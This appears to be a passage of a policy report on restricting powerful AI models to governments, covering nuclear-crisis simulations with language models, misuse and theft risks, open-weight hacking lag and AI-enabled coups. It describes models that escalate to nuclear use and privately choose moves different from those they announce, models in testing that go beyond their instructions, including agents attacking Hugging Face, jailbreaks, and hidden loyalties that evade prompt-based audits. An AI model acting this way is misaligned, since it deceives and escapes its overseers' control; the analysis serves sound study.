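Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory helps design American nuclear weapons. In July 2025 Anthropic said the laboratory would make Claude available to more than 10,000 staff to support work on nuclear deterrence, energy security and materials science. The announcement included no results. Livermore is one of the National Nuclear Security Administration's laboratories, so the project may have stopped or shrunk when that agency paused its work with Anthropic's models in early 2026. Other laboratories could check any published results, such as an experiment on a new alloy, by repeating the work, but they could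 not do this for classified weapons calculations.

### Language models in simulated crises

Outsiders cannot watch models advise real commanders, so researchers have tested public models in invented crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early experiment. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a professor at King's College London, had newer models play nuclear crises against each other. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) then built *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a much larger set of single questions. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, the company behind Defense Llama.

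| | Rivera and colleagues | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2, and a GPT-4 without safety training | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | Eight, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Set-up | Eight countries run by copies of one model for 14 turns | Two nuclear powers, for up to 40 turns | One question with a fixed list of answers |
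| Size | 150 runs | 21 games, 329 turns | 151 scenarios, about 380,000 answers |
| Measure | Score for the severity of each country's actions | Ladder from surrender to all-out nuclear war | Share of answers that threaten or use nuclear weapons |
| Main result | All models escalated at first; some used nuclear weapons in rare cases | Nuclear weapons used in 95% of games | Threat or use in 8–23% of answers, use in under 2% |

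Rivera and colleagues gave each country 27 possible actions and scored them by severity. De-escalation scored −2, ordinary diplomacy 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and a nuclear attack 60, and a country's score for a turn was the sum of its actions' scores. GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02 in a scenario that began without a conflict, but most of the other increases were not statistically significant. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. The version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in about 7% of its actions, which suggests that this training affects a model's strategic choices as well as its refusals.

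Those models are now obsolete, but Payne's newer ones were hardly more restrained. Each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models had eight ways to make concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and never used any of them. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step that a rule simulating accidents escalated to all-out war.

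GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. It lost every game without a deadline because it held back while its opponents escalated. With a deadline, it won 75% of its games and used nuclear weapons in all of them. It also refused nearly all the soldiers' questions in EdgeRunner's test, so a model that often refuses questions won't necessarily give cautious strategic advice.

The rules partly explain this, because they gave a player trying to win good reasons to escalate. The side that acted more forcefully usually gained territory, a large enough lead won the game, and the victory conditions did not penalise civilian deaths. In some scenarios, the model was also told that its opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistics.

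Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use, but they measured the share of answers that chose it, while Payne measured the share of games that included it. A small rate per answer can become a large risk over a long crisis. The average game in Payne's tournament involved about 31 choices. If a model chose nuclear use 2% of the time, independently at each choice, nearly half of games that long would include it.

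Their most useful finding for a real commander is that the same model often gave different answers to the same question. They asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 21% of these questions, GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 13%. An officer would have to ask more than once to see this variation, and even consistent answers are not necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

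Small changes to the prompt also affect how models respond. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland, and all eight models escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion and less when it emphasised law and self-determination. Jensen and colleagues also cite a finding that some models recommend nuclear strikes far less often when they reason in Japanese. The way a staff officer words a request could therefore unintentionally influence the advice.

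The simulations do not show what would happen in a real headquarters. The researchers tested public models, without the instructions, documents and further training that a government version would have. A commander can reject advice, ask for other options or consult allies. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The simulations are better evidence of how reliable a model's advice is than of how likely war is.

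The three experiments also had no human players, so they can't show whether a model is more aggressive than the officers it would advise. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. But the people and models in that study worked separately, and officers are more likely to work with a model. A more relevant experiment would give the same crisis to officers with and without a model and compare their decisions. The Pentagon is in the best position to run it, because outsiders can't get the government versions of the models.

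## Which catastrophic risks fall when only states have access?

Keeping a dangerous model from the public lowers the risk from terrorists and criminals, but only until somebody publishes an equally capable one. It does much less to reduce the other catastrophic risks. A state can still misuse the model, have it stolen or make a fatal mistake with it, and restricting access doesn't change how the model behaves.

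### The argument for restricted access

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can make an inability case if tests show that its model lacks a dangerous skill, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Once the model has the skill, the developer must instead argue that safeguards stop people from using the model to do severe harm. One such safeguard is to limit the skill to vetted users and approved purposes. Anthropic used this kind of reasoning when it decided to withhold Mythos.

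Vetting could work like the "know your customer" checks that banks run. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), the developer verifies, for instance, that a user does virus research at a university, and bans anyone who breaks the terms. Anthropic now vets the organisations in its least restricted access tier together with the US government, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also favours identity checks, and suggests that developers could remove some safeguards for enterprise customers. Removing them treats an organisation's good reputation as evidence about everyone who works there, and giving a model to a state involves the same assumption about a far larger workforce.

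For a model that only states can use, the argument has to establish that:

- the vetting admits people with a legitimate need and keeps out those likely to misuse the model;
- nobody else can reach it by borrowing an account, going through a contractor or stealing the weights;
- approved users rarely misuse it, and safeguards stop most of those who try;
- no equally capable model is freely available;
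- the states themselves won't cause comparable harm with it, by accident or on purpose.

Developers have little evidence about how approved users behave on classified networks. Anthropic can't read the prompts analysts give Claude Gov, so it could not show that misuse is rare even if that were true.

### A simple model of misuse

A formula helps to show how the number of users and the quality of the safeguards interact:

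expected successful attempts = N × m × (1 − b)

N is the number of people with access, m is the share of them who would misuse the model, and b is the share of misuse attempts that the safeguards block. An attempt counts as successful here if the person gets the dangerous help. Causing a catastrophe would still take materials, skill and luck.

All the numbers in this table are invented, including the assumption that one person in a million would misuse the model.

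| Deployment | N | m | b | Expected successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model with strong safeguards | 10,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.9 | 1 |
| State version, wide access | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| State version, narrow access | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.0009 |

The state version with a million users is hardly safer than the public model. It has a tenth of the users, but its weak safeguards let through nine times as large a share of attempts. With those safeguards, it is safer only if it has fewer than about 1.1 million users. A government system could realistically be that large, since GenAI.mil, which offers ordinary commercial models, has about 1.7 million users. With only 1,000 users, the risk is more than 1,000 times lower than the public model's, even with weak safeguards.

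Cleared staff may be less likely than the public to misuse a model. If only one in ten million would misuse it, the formula would give 0.09 for a million users. But the formula treats every attempt as equally harmful, and a weapons specialist could do more damage with the same answer than an amateur.

The blocked share also depends on how often a person can try. If a classifier stops nine requests in ten and a user makes 20 independent requests, the chance that it stops them all is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. On a public service, the developer can ban the user after the first few requests, but on a network where the developer can't see requests, only the agency can ban the user.

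The formula also leaves out people who obtain the model without permission. Suppose thieves have a 1% chance of getting the narrow version and, if they do, ten of them want to misuse it and nothing blocks them. That adds 0.01 × 10, or 0.1 expected successful attempts, over 100 times the figure for approved users. When only a small group has access, preventing theft matters far more than further vetting.

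The formula also omits harm that a state orders, because an official who follows an order to use the model for mass surveillance or an attack isn't an unauthorised user.

### Terrorists and criminals

State-only access keeps the model from terrorists and ordinary criminals unless they reach it indirectly. This is the best reason for the policy, especially for biological weapons. A small group that wants to kill large numbers of people may lack expertise, and a capable public model could supply some of it if its safeguards failed. A public model's safeguards have to withstand everyone who tests them. Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its launch, though only in a narrow way.

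Hackers have more alternatives. In June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In August, the security company Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Withholding Mythos can't prevent attacks like these, and it denies criminals only the skill Mythos has beyond that of models they can already download.

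### Insiders and the unauthorised use of Mythos

Anthropic's restriction on Mythos failed on its first day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this on 21 April, citing documents and an unnamed source. The source said that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, and had used it regularly since. According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for a third-party contractor, and this helped the group get in.

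Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected (Tech Brew, 2026). This is reassuring about the weights, since people who use a model through someone else's account don't hold a copy and the company can shut them out. The report is still a concern because the restriction was meant to control who used the model. The list of about 50 member organisations includes everyone they employ and, in some cases, their contractors' staff. The forum had access to Mythos two weeks before CISA's lack of access became news.

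A classified network would have been harder for the group to enter, but agencies also employ contractors. Edward Snowden was a contractor when he copied a large collection of NSA documents in 2013. Clearances and audits reduce the risk that a contractor like him misuses a model, and limiting access to a short list of users reduces it further. Giving many people access, even on a secret network, would undo part of that gain, as the formula suggests.

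### Theft of the weights

Restricting a model has mixed effects on theft. A developer that serves fewer customers can keep the weights in fewer places. Vetted access also makes distillation harder, because a rival company can't easily collect millions of answers from a model it isn't allowed to query.

However, withholding a model makes it a more attractive target for theft. A foreign intelligence service can pay to use a public model, perhaps under a false name, and take its time testing the safeguards. If only another country's agencies can use the strongest model, stealing it may be the quickest way to get the same capability.

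### State cyber and biological programmes

A government that gives a model to its own agencies would probably do so even if the public had it too, so restricting access doesn't create state hacking or state weapons research. It does make the model more useful for attack, because only the state has it.

If only one agency has a model that can find a certain flaw in a common operating system, it can report the flaw to the manufacturer so that everyone can be protected, or keep it secret and use it to break into foreign computers. If others had the model, they might soon find the flaw too, so the agency would gain less by keeping it secret. The NSA faced a similar choice over a flaw in Windows and kept its exploit, EternalBlue, secret. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed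 it, and in May the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

Biological programmes are harder to assess because almost nothing about them is public. A state laboratory already employs experts, who would probably learn less from a model than a novice would. But the laboratory also has the equipment, samples and money that a terrorist group usually lacks, so it can more easily act on what it learns. Treaties have not always prevented state weapons programmes. The Soviet Union ran a large secret one after joining the Biological Weapons Convention. Firm refusals and classifiers would help if the government versions of models keep them for biology.

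Exclusive access in one country might also lead its rivals to speed up their own programmes, though the size of this effect is uncertain because they could be racing anyway.

### Military accidents

Armed forces can make fatal mistakes with a model whether or not the public has it. Vetting staff doesn't prevent these mistakes, because nobody intends misuse. An air-defence officer with a perfect record may act on a model's summary that leaves out a civilian flight.

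Secrecy probably makes such accidents somewhat more likely. When a public model has a fault, millions of users may encounter it and researchers can publish it. A government version has fewer users, and its developer may hear nothing about their problems. Military organisations have long experience with dangerous equipment, and their acceptance tests may be stricter than a company's. But testers who ask each question only once can miss the kind of inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found in public models.

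### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it in time to prevent serious harm. In several incidents in 2026, models in restricted testing went beyond their instructions. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) describes one of these incidents, an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

Restricting access does little about the cause, because a model's tendencies come from its training. A restriction to states would also begin only after the developer and a few testers had run the model, often with some safeguards switched off to measure its full abilities.

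Restricting access to states could still help a little, because a model that runs in three data centres is easier to shut down than one that thousands of companies have connected to their email, code and bank accounts. The benefit shrinks if the state connects the model to its own sensitive systems, where a failure could be worse and the developer may be unable to monitor it or intervene.

### How long does a restriction last?

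Restricting a model to governments protects the public from its capabilities only until anyone can download an equally capable model. The usual estimate of how long this protection lasts is the open-weight lag, the time between the release of a closed model, which people can use only through its developer, and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well.

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one general score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best open-weight models of 2026 trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For hacking alone, the newest estimate is longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, assessed GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another Chinese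 model, for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Source | Published | What it measured | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or taking a program apart to see how it works. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. AISI also tested the models on attacks against simulated company networks, including the 32-step attack that Mythos had completed. There GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it had fewer such networks.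 In the United States, CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older.

AISI and Barry used different tests and models, so the difference between their estimates doesn't show that the gap grew between July and October. Both estimates suggest that restricting access to hacking ability works for about half a year before open-weight models catch up. Counting from April 2026, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos between August and November. AISI warned, though, that the earlier gaps don't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos made.

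So far the evidence suggests they have not quite done so. GLM-5.3 appeared in August, so by Barry's estimate it matched the closed models of January or February, before Mythos. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released after GLM-5.2 came out, on 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder.

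Other tests show a much smaller gap. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, tested models on multi-step attacks against simulated corporate networks. A DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the OpenAI cyber model available only to trusted partners, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. One explanation is that the best closed models are furthest ahead on the hardest work, such as writing a new exploit, which many attacks don't require. If so, restricting the strongest model does more to prevent sophisticated attacks than common ones.

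Open models are also cheaper to run. One long run on AISI's simulated network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could afford many more attempts with a weaker open model. Safeguards rarely stopped the testers. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, and they asked again. In the formula, b is close to zero for an open-weight model, and N covers anyone with enough computing power.

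These measurements concern hacking, and AISI cautions against inferring the gap in other fields from them. The same six months would also help less in biology. Companies can use the time to make lasting repairs to software, but a vaccine for a new pathogen can be developed, tested and distributed only after scientists know which pathogen they face. A restriction on biological capability would therefore have to last much longer to do as much good, unless governments used the time to improve outbreak surveillance and the capacity to make vaccines quickly.

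How long the restriction lasts also depends on companies that American officials don't control. Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos, but published the weights within weeks. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models don't cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Even if they did, they could hardly stop a Chinese company from publishing one.

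### What defenders did with the head start

The clearest success is Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. That is about 14 times its earlier monthly rate. Mozilla may also have assigned more people to the work, but staffing alone seems very unlikely to explain such an increase.

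Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities across Glasswing partners between April and July. It surveyed only some partners and believes the true number is at least five times higher. Both figures count flaws that were found, and finding a flaw improves security only if someone repairs it.

Repairs have been much slower where volunteers maintain the software. By May, Anthropic had used Mythos to collect 23,019 possible flaws in 281 open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 and confirmed 1,726 of them, but the projects had fixed only 97. The firms probably didn't review a random sample, so the other 21,000 may contain a higher share of false alarms. Mythos had also rated eight of the published flaws as critical, but independent reviewers kept that rating for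 only one.

The security company VulnCheck reported in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that by November the list had 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Since September, the list had grown by nearly 12,000 findings, with 15 more marked as fixed. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. KIberblick countered in *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, that the list covers only open-source software, so it would not include a flaw that Microsoft or Cisco found and quietly fixed in its own product.

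Both can be right, and the Firefox figures support KIberblick. An organisation with paid engineers can use the head start, while a volunteer who receives 40 reports has to work out which are real before fixing any. Giving more people access to the model would not solve this, but money for maintainers might, and so might AI tools that propose and test repairs along with the reports.

Even a published fix creates a danger, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new, find the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't updated. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could do this without human help for 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open model, turned fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Defenders therefore have to both write and install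 a fix before their head start runs out.

The response to flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of websites, shows how coordination can work. A researcher found a critical flaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the security company Wiz independently found the same flaw and another. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* reports that, according to OpenAI, PHP's maintainers and several companies and agencies, including CISA, spent two months preparing before the fixes came out on 21 October.

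The preparation did not prevent every attack. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the announcement, according to *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, by the security company Hacktron. Attackers later took control of 24 firewalls, two of which belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Confirmed break-ins were much rarer than attempts. Hacktron found that frontier models could adapt the PHP attack to a new target in hours, while the open models it tried could not do it at all. This is limited evidence that keeping attackers on weaker models reduced the damage, since it comes from a security vendor's own test.

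In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, AI researcher Lambert (2026) doubts that the head start mattered so much. He had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. He thought there would have been more attacks, but that they would only have sped up an existing trend. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month without causing a disaster. After the October attacks, he largely held this view but admitted that he was nervous about it.

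His argument is a useful check on the more dramatic warnings, but it has two weaknesses. It assumes that GLM-5.3 is as capable as Mythos, which Barry's estimate contradicts. Also, if Mythos had been released openly in April, attackers would have had it before Mozilla and the others made their repairs, whereas GLM-5.3 arrived after months of repairs. That head start might partly explain why there was no disaster in the autumn.

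Restrictions can also hurt defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face first tried American frontier models for its defence, then turned to GLM-5.2, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that open systems that stop one attack can help to stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't. His point is strongest for organisations that are slow to update, while Delangue's is strongest for those with engineers who can deploy a model immediately.

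State-only access would keep the strongest models from Mozilla's engineers, PHP's maintainers and the staff of Wiz, because they don't work for governments. If only agencies had models like Mythos, an agency that found a flaw in Firefox would have to tell Mozilla before anyone could fix it, and it might prefer to keep the flaw secret for its own use.

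## Does state-only access concentrate power?

Giving only governments access to a strong model increases the power of the officials who control it and makes it harder for everyone else to check them. The effect is modest at present, because models mostly advise people, who still make and carry out the decisions. Some researchers fear that the concentration of power could become extreme once models can do the work of soldiers, analysts and civil servants on their own.

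### How AI could make a coup easier

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country, including an established democracy. The argument starts from the fact that even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. In 1973, for example, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. A third official carried out the order, but the refusals helped cause a public outcry, and Nixon left office ten months later.

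A ruler who needs fewer people to carry out a plan is less likely to face a refusal or a leak. Suppose a plan to turn an agency against the president's opponents needs 50 people, each with a 5% chance of refusing or leaking it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses or leaks it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If software does most of the work and the plan needs only five people, that chance rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

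These numbers are invented, and real people influence each other. One general's refusal may encourage others to refuse, but Davidson and colleagues note that coups often succeed because the plotters convince everyone that they have already won.

Running more copies of a model doesn't raise the chance of a refusal as much as employing more people does, because the copies share the same weights and will tend to respond alike. A ruler who gets a refusal from a model can also reword the request and try again, as the British testers did when DeepSeek's model declined a task. Replacing a civil servant who refuses takes longer and attracts attention.

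Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could weaken the check that human refusal provides. One is for a leader to replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. In one of their scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that soldiers would have refused. The whole army would not need to be automated for a coup to succeed. In 1967, sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, because nobody else in the armed forces stopped them.

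AI systems could also have a hidden loyalty, behaving normally in every test while secretly serving one person. Davidson and colleagues think the person most likely to create such a loyalty is the head of an AI company, who has more influence over training than any politician. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, the head could tell one generation to pass the loyalty on to the next without any employee knowing. The loyalty might eventually reach the systems that a defence ministry buys.

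Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to models much stronger than anyone else's. They could use these models to plan a political strategy, find legal loopholes, break into military computers or design weapons, without first having loyal robots in the army. Exclusive access would also make the other methods easier, because a leader could ask the models how to get loyal systems into the armed forces.

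All of this depends on AI far more capable than the models of April 2025, when the report appeared. Davidson and colleagues describe systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and a single company could run millions of copies of them. The scenarios that rely on military force also require machines that can replace soldiers.

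### How close are present deployments?

| Method | What present deployments already have | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce loyal to one leader | A customer that wants fewer refusals, and contracts that allow anything lawful | Models that can replace most staff; any known loyalty to a particular official |
| Hidden loyalty | Government versions that no independent auditor is known to have examined | Any evidence that somebody has trained one in |
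| Exclusive access | Withheld models, and a US policy that can give agencies a head start | A long lead over everyone else; a single supplier |

The Pentagon wants models that obey, and in that respect its demands resemble the conditions for a loyal workforce. In January 2026, Hegseth said at SpaceX that his department's AI "will not be woke" and "will work for us" (Angelo, 2026, *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to ‘woke AI’ startup Anthropic*). The department's request to OpenAI for minimal refusal rates fits that aim, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic may make developers warier of training models to refuse.

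However, a model that obeys whoever is logged in would help an inspector examine Hegseth's spending as readily as it would help Hegseth. Nothing public suggests that any government version favours a particular official. Models also haven't replaced the people who could object. Staff use GenAI.mil mainly to draft and search, and Emil Michael says that people still draw up the target lists. The voice-controlled drone swarms that the Pentagon is developing would leave fewer people in a position to object, since one officer could direct aircraft that once needed many pilots.

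A slower loss of democratic checks might not require superhuman models. Political scientists call it backsliding when an elected leader removes the limits on his power step by step, often legally. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff, and that cheap AI labour would let a leader use them selectively against opponents. Finding a fault in the tax records of every donor to an opposition party would once have taken hundreds of auditors. A current model could read the records and pick out the oddities for a few auditors to pursue. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees in 1989 to watch some 16 million people, and each employee was a possible leak. If surveillance needs only a few hundred analysts, the risk of leaks protects citizens much less. The condition that AI must be far more capable therefore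 seems to hold for a sudden coup but to understate the risk of gradual abuse.

Hidden loyalties are a more distant risk. Researchers have trained models that conceal their aims until a signal appears, but Davidson and colleagues judged in 2025 that such deception was basic and easy to discover. They thought that installing it in a major model would take a lot of technical work, which coworkers would probably notice. They also cite an experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams that could see the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not.

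That result matters for government versions because the Pentagon tests Claude much as the unsuccessful team did, by giving it prompts and comparing the answers, so it might miss a hidden loyalty. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon feared a milder version of this, that a supplier could hide rules in its model, although the limits Anthropic actually insisted on were public. Using several suppliers helps because a model from one company can check another's work. The eight companies the Pentagon approved in May 2026 include at least three that train frontier models, so in this respect it is safer than when it relied on Claude alone.

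Exclusive access is the condition that existing policy comes closest to meeting, because it is the purpose of withholding a model. But Mythos was never exclusive to the state, since most of the organisations with access were companies. Trump's order can give agencies sole access to a new model for up to 30 days, and open-weight models usually catch up within months. A government could do real damage with a hacking tool in that time, but it would struggle to build a lasting advantage. Mythos also had trouble with a well-defended simulated network, and a coup by hacking would require seizing many defended military systems at once.

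A short lead would matter more if AI progress became much faster. Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates. At that speed, nine times the usual, a 30-day head start would be worth about nine months of progress at recent rates. This is one researcher's forecast about an event that has not happened, and rivals that automated their research soon afterwards would speed up too. Still, a head start that looks harmless now might become harmful, even if the rule that grants it never changed.

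### The case for democratic control

If restricting a model to states concentrates power, so does letting its developer decide how states may use it. Harvard's Ash Center (2024) made this argument about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In a democracy the people are supposed to govern, yet a few people at a few companies were deciding whether to build a technology that would affect everyone. A better-designed board of directors does not solve this, because a board cannot represent the public. The same reasoning applies to decisions about how an army uses the technology.

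In 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Elon Musk turned down a request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea, where Ukraine was planning to attack the Russian fleet. By his own account, he didn't want his company to take part in a major act of war. Whether or not he was right, no voter in Ukraine or the United States had chosen him to decide. His company SpaceX is now one of the Pentagon's eight AI suppliers.

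Company rules are also hard to apply. Fortune (2026) reported that the government thought limits set by developers would be needlessly restrictive, with too many grey areas for the models to remain useful. If a base installs cameras that recognise everyone who passes its gate, some people would call it security and others mass surveillance. Somebody has to decide, and it is natural to want that person to be an official whom a court can overrule and a president can dismiss.

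The Democrats' victories in the November 2026 elections will let their committee chairs demand the Pentagon contracts that Senator Warren could previously only request.

The argument for state-only access supports control by a democracy, but such access gives the model to an executive branch whose classified work voters and courts rarely see. Many states are not democracies, so a general policy of restricting models to states would also favour governments that voters cannot remove. States can also imprison people, which companies cannot do. If a developer abuses its position, customers can leave and the state can prosecute, but citizens abused by the state have fewer ways to escape or seek redress.

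An aircraft maker can reasonably leave decisions about targets to its customer because military law requires the crew to refuse a plainly unlawful order. Software that takes over part of the crew's work has no such duty unless someone trains it to refuse, so Hegseth's comparison of Anthropic with Boeing leaves out a safeguard. Salon's *Hegseth threatens Anthropic over killer AI limits* (2026) connected the threat to compel Anthropic with the administration's wider quarrel with "those who have a problem with illegal orders".

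The comparison is limited because a soldier's duty is to refuse unlawful orders, and Anthropic also refused lawful ones. A model that declined only plainly unlawful requests would be closer to the soldier. A contract for "all lawful purposes" would not, on its face, forbid such a model, and the democratic argument gives no reason to object to it. The difficulty is practical, because a model has only the information its user provides. Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems to be easier to fool than people, and a leader could use a strong AI adviser to search for a legal justification that the systems would accept.

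*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) uses the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a narrow corridor, in which liberty survives where the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. The paper argues that AGI could push a country out of this corridor by helping officials watch and control everyone, or by strengthening private groups until the state can no longer govern them. On this view, denying governments the best models would be a mistake if companies, gangs and foreign powers had them.

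Bullock and colleagues also expect real benefits from AI in government. It could make public services cheaper and faster, and decisions more consistent. They cite American tax audits, which fall heavily on poor families who claim a tax credit, partly because an older automated system can handle only simple returns. A more capable system could examine the complicated returns of the rich. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats every increase in state capacity as a threat, but governments can use AI without denying the public access to it.

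### How good is the nuclear comparison?

States already keep the most dangerous weapons to themselves, and few people think nuclear warheads should be for sale. The precedent is encouraging in some ways. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states, and some eighty years after the first bomb was built, only nine states have nuclear weapons. No terrorist group is known to have acquired one.

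*Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology because each can be useful and enormously destructive. Wang founded Scale AI, which sells Defense Llama to the Pentagon, so he had a commercial interest in treating AI as a matter of national security. The paper argues that states should keep dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists, as they do uranium. But its closest equivalent to uranium is the advanced chip. A government can count chips and track their shipments, while anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can make more. The comparison therefore supports controlling hardware better than it supports reserving particular models for governments, especially when an open model may match them within months.

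The analogy with nuclear weapons is weakest on the question of power. A state monopoly on nuclear weapons does little to change the relationship between a government and its own citizens, because a president can use a warhead to threaten a foreign enemy but not to learn who organised a protest. A state monopoly on strong AI could change that relationship a great deal. A president could use a language model to identify protest organisers every day, and they might never know. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself warns that surveillance by AI might sustain an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

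Nuclear weapons programmes are also easier to monitor than AI use. Inspectors can measure the uranium at an enrichment plant, and other countries can detect a nuclear test. A data centre looks the same from outside whether its models are translating manuals or sorting people by their politics.

The state monopoly on nuclear weapons has also concentrated power within the government, in the president rather than Congress. The US president can order a launch without asking Congress. People still have to carry out the order, and a more automated military would lose that check.

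The treaties on biological and chemical weapons forbid even states to have them. For a model that can help design a pathogen, the better rule may be that no government uses it for weapons and that the few laboratories allowed to use it for defence accept inspection. Officials who ask for such a model because states already have dangerous weapons are relying on the nuclear precedent and ignoring the ban on biological weapons.

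### Four kinds of concentration

People who say that state-only access concentrates power can mean four things, and a policy may reduce one kind while increasing another.

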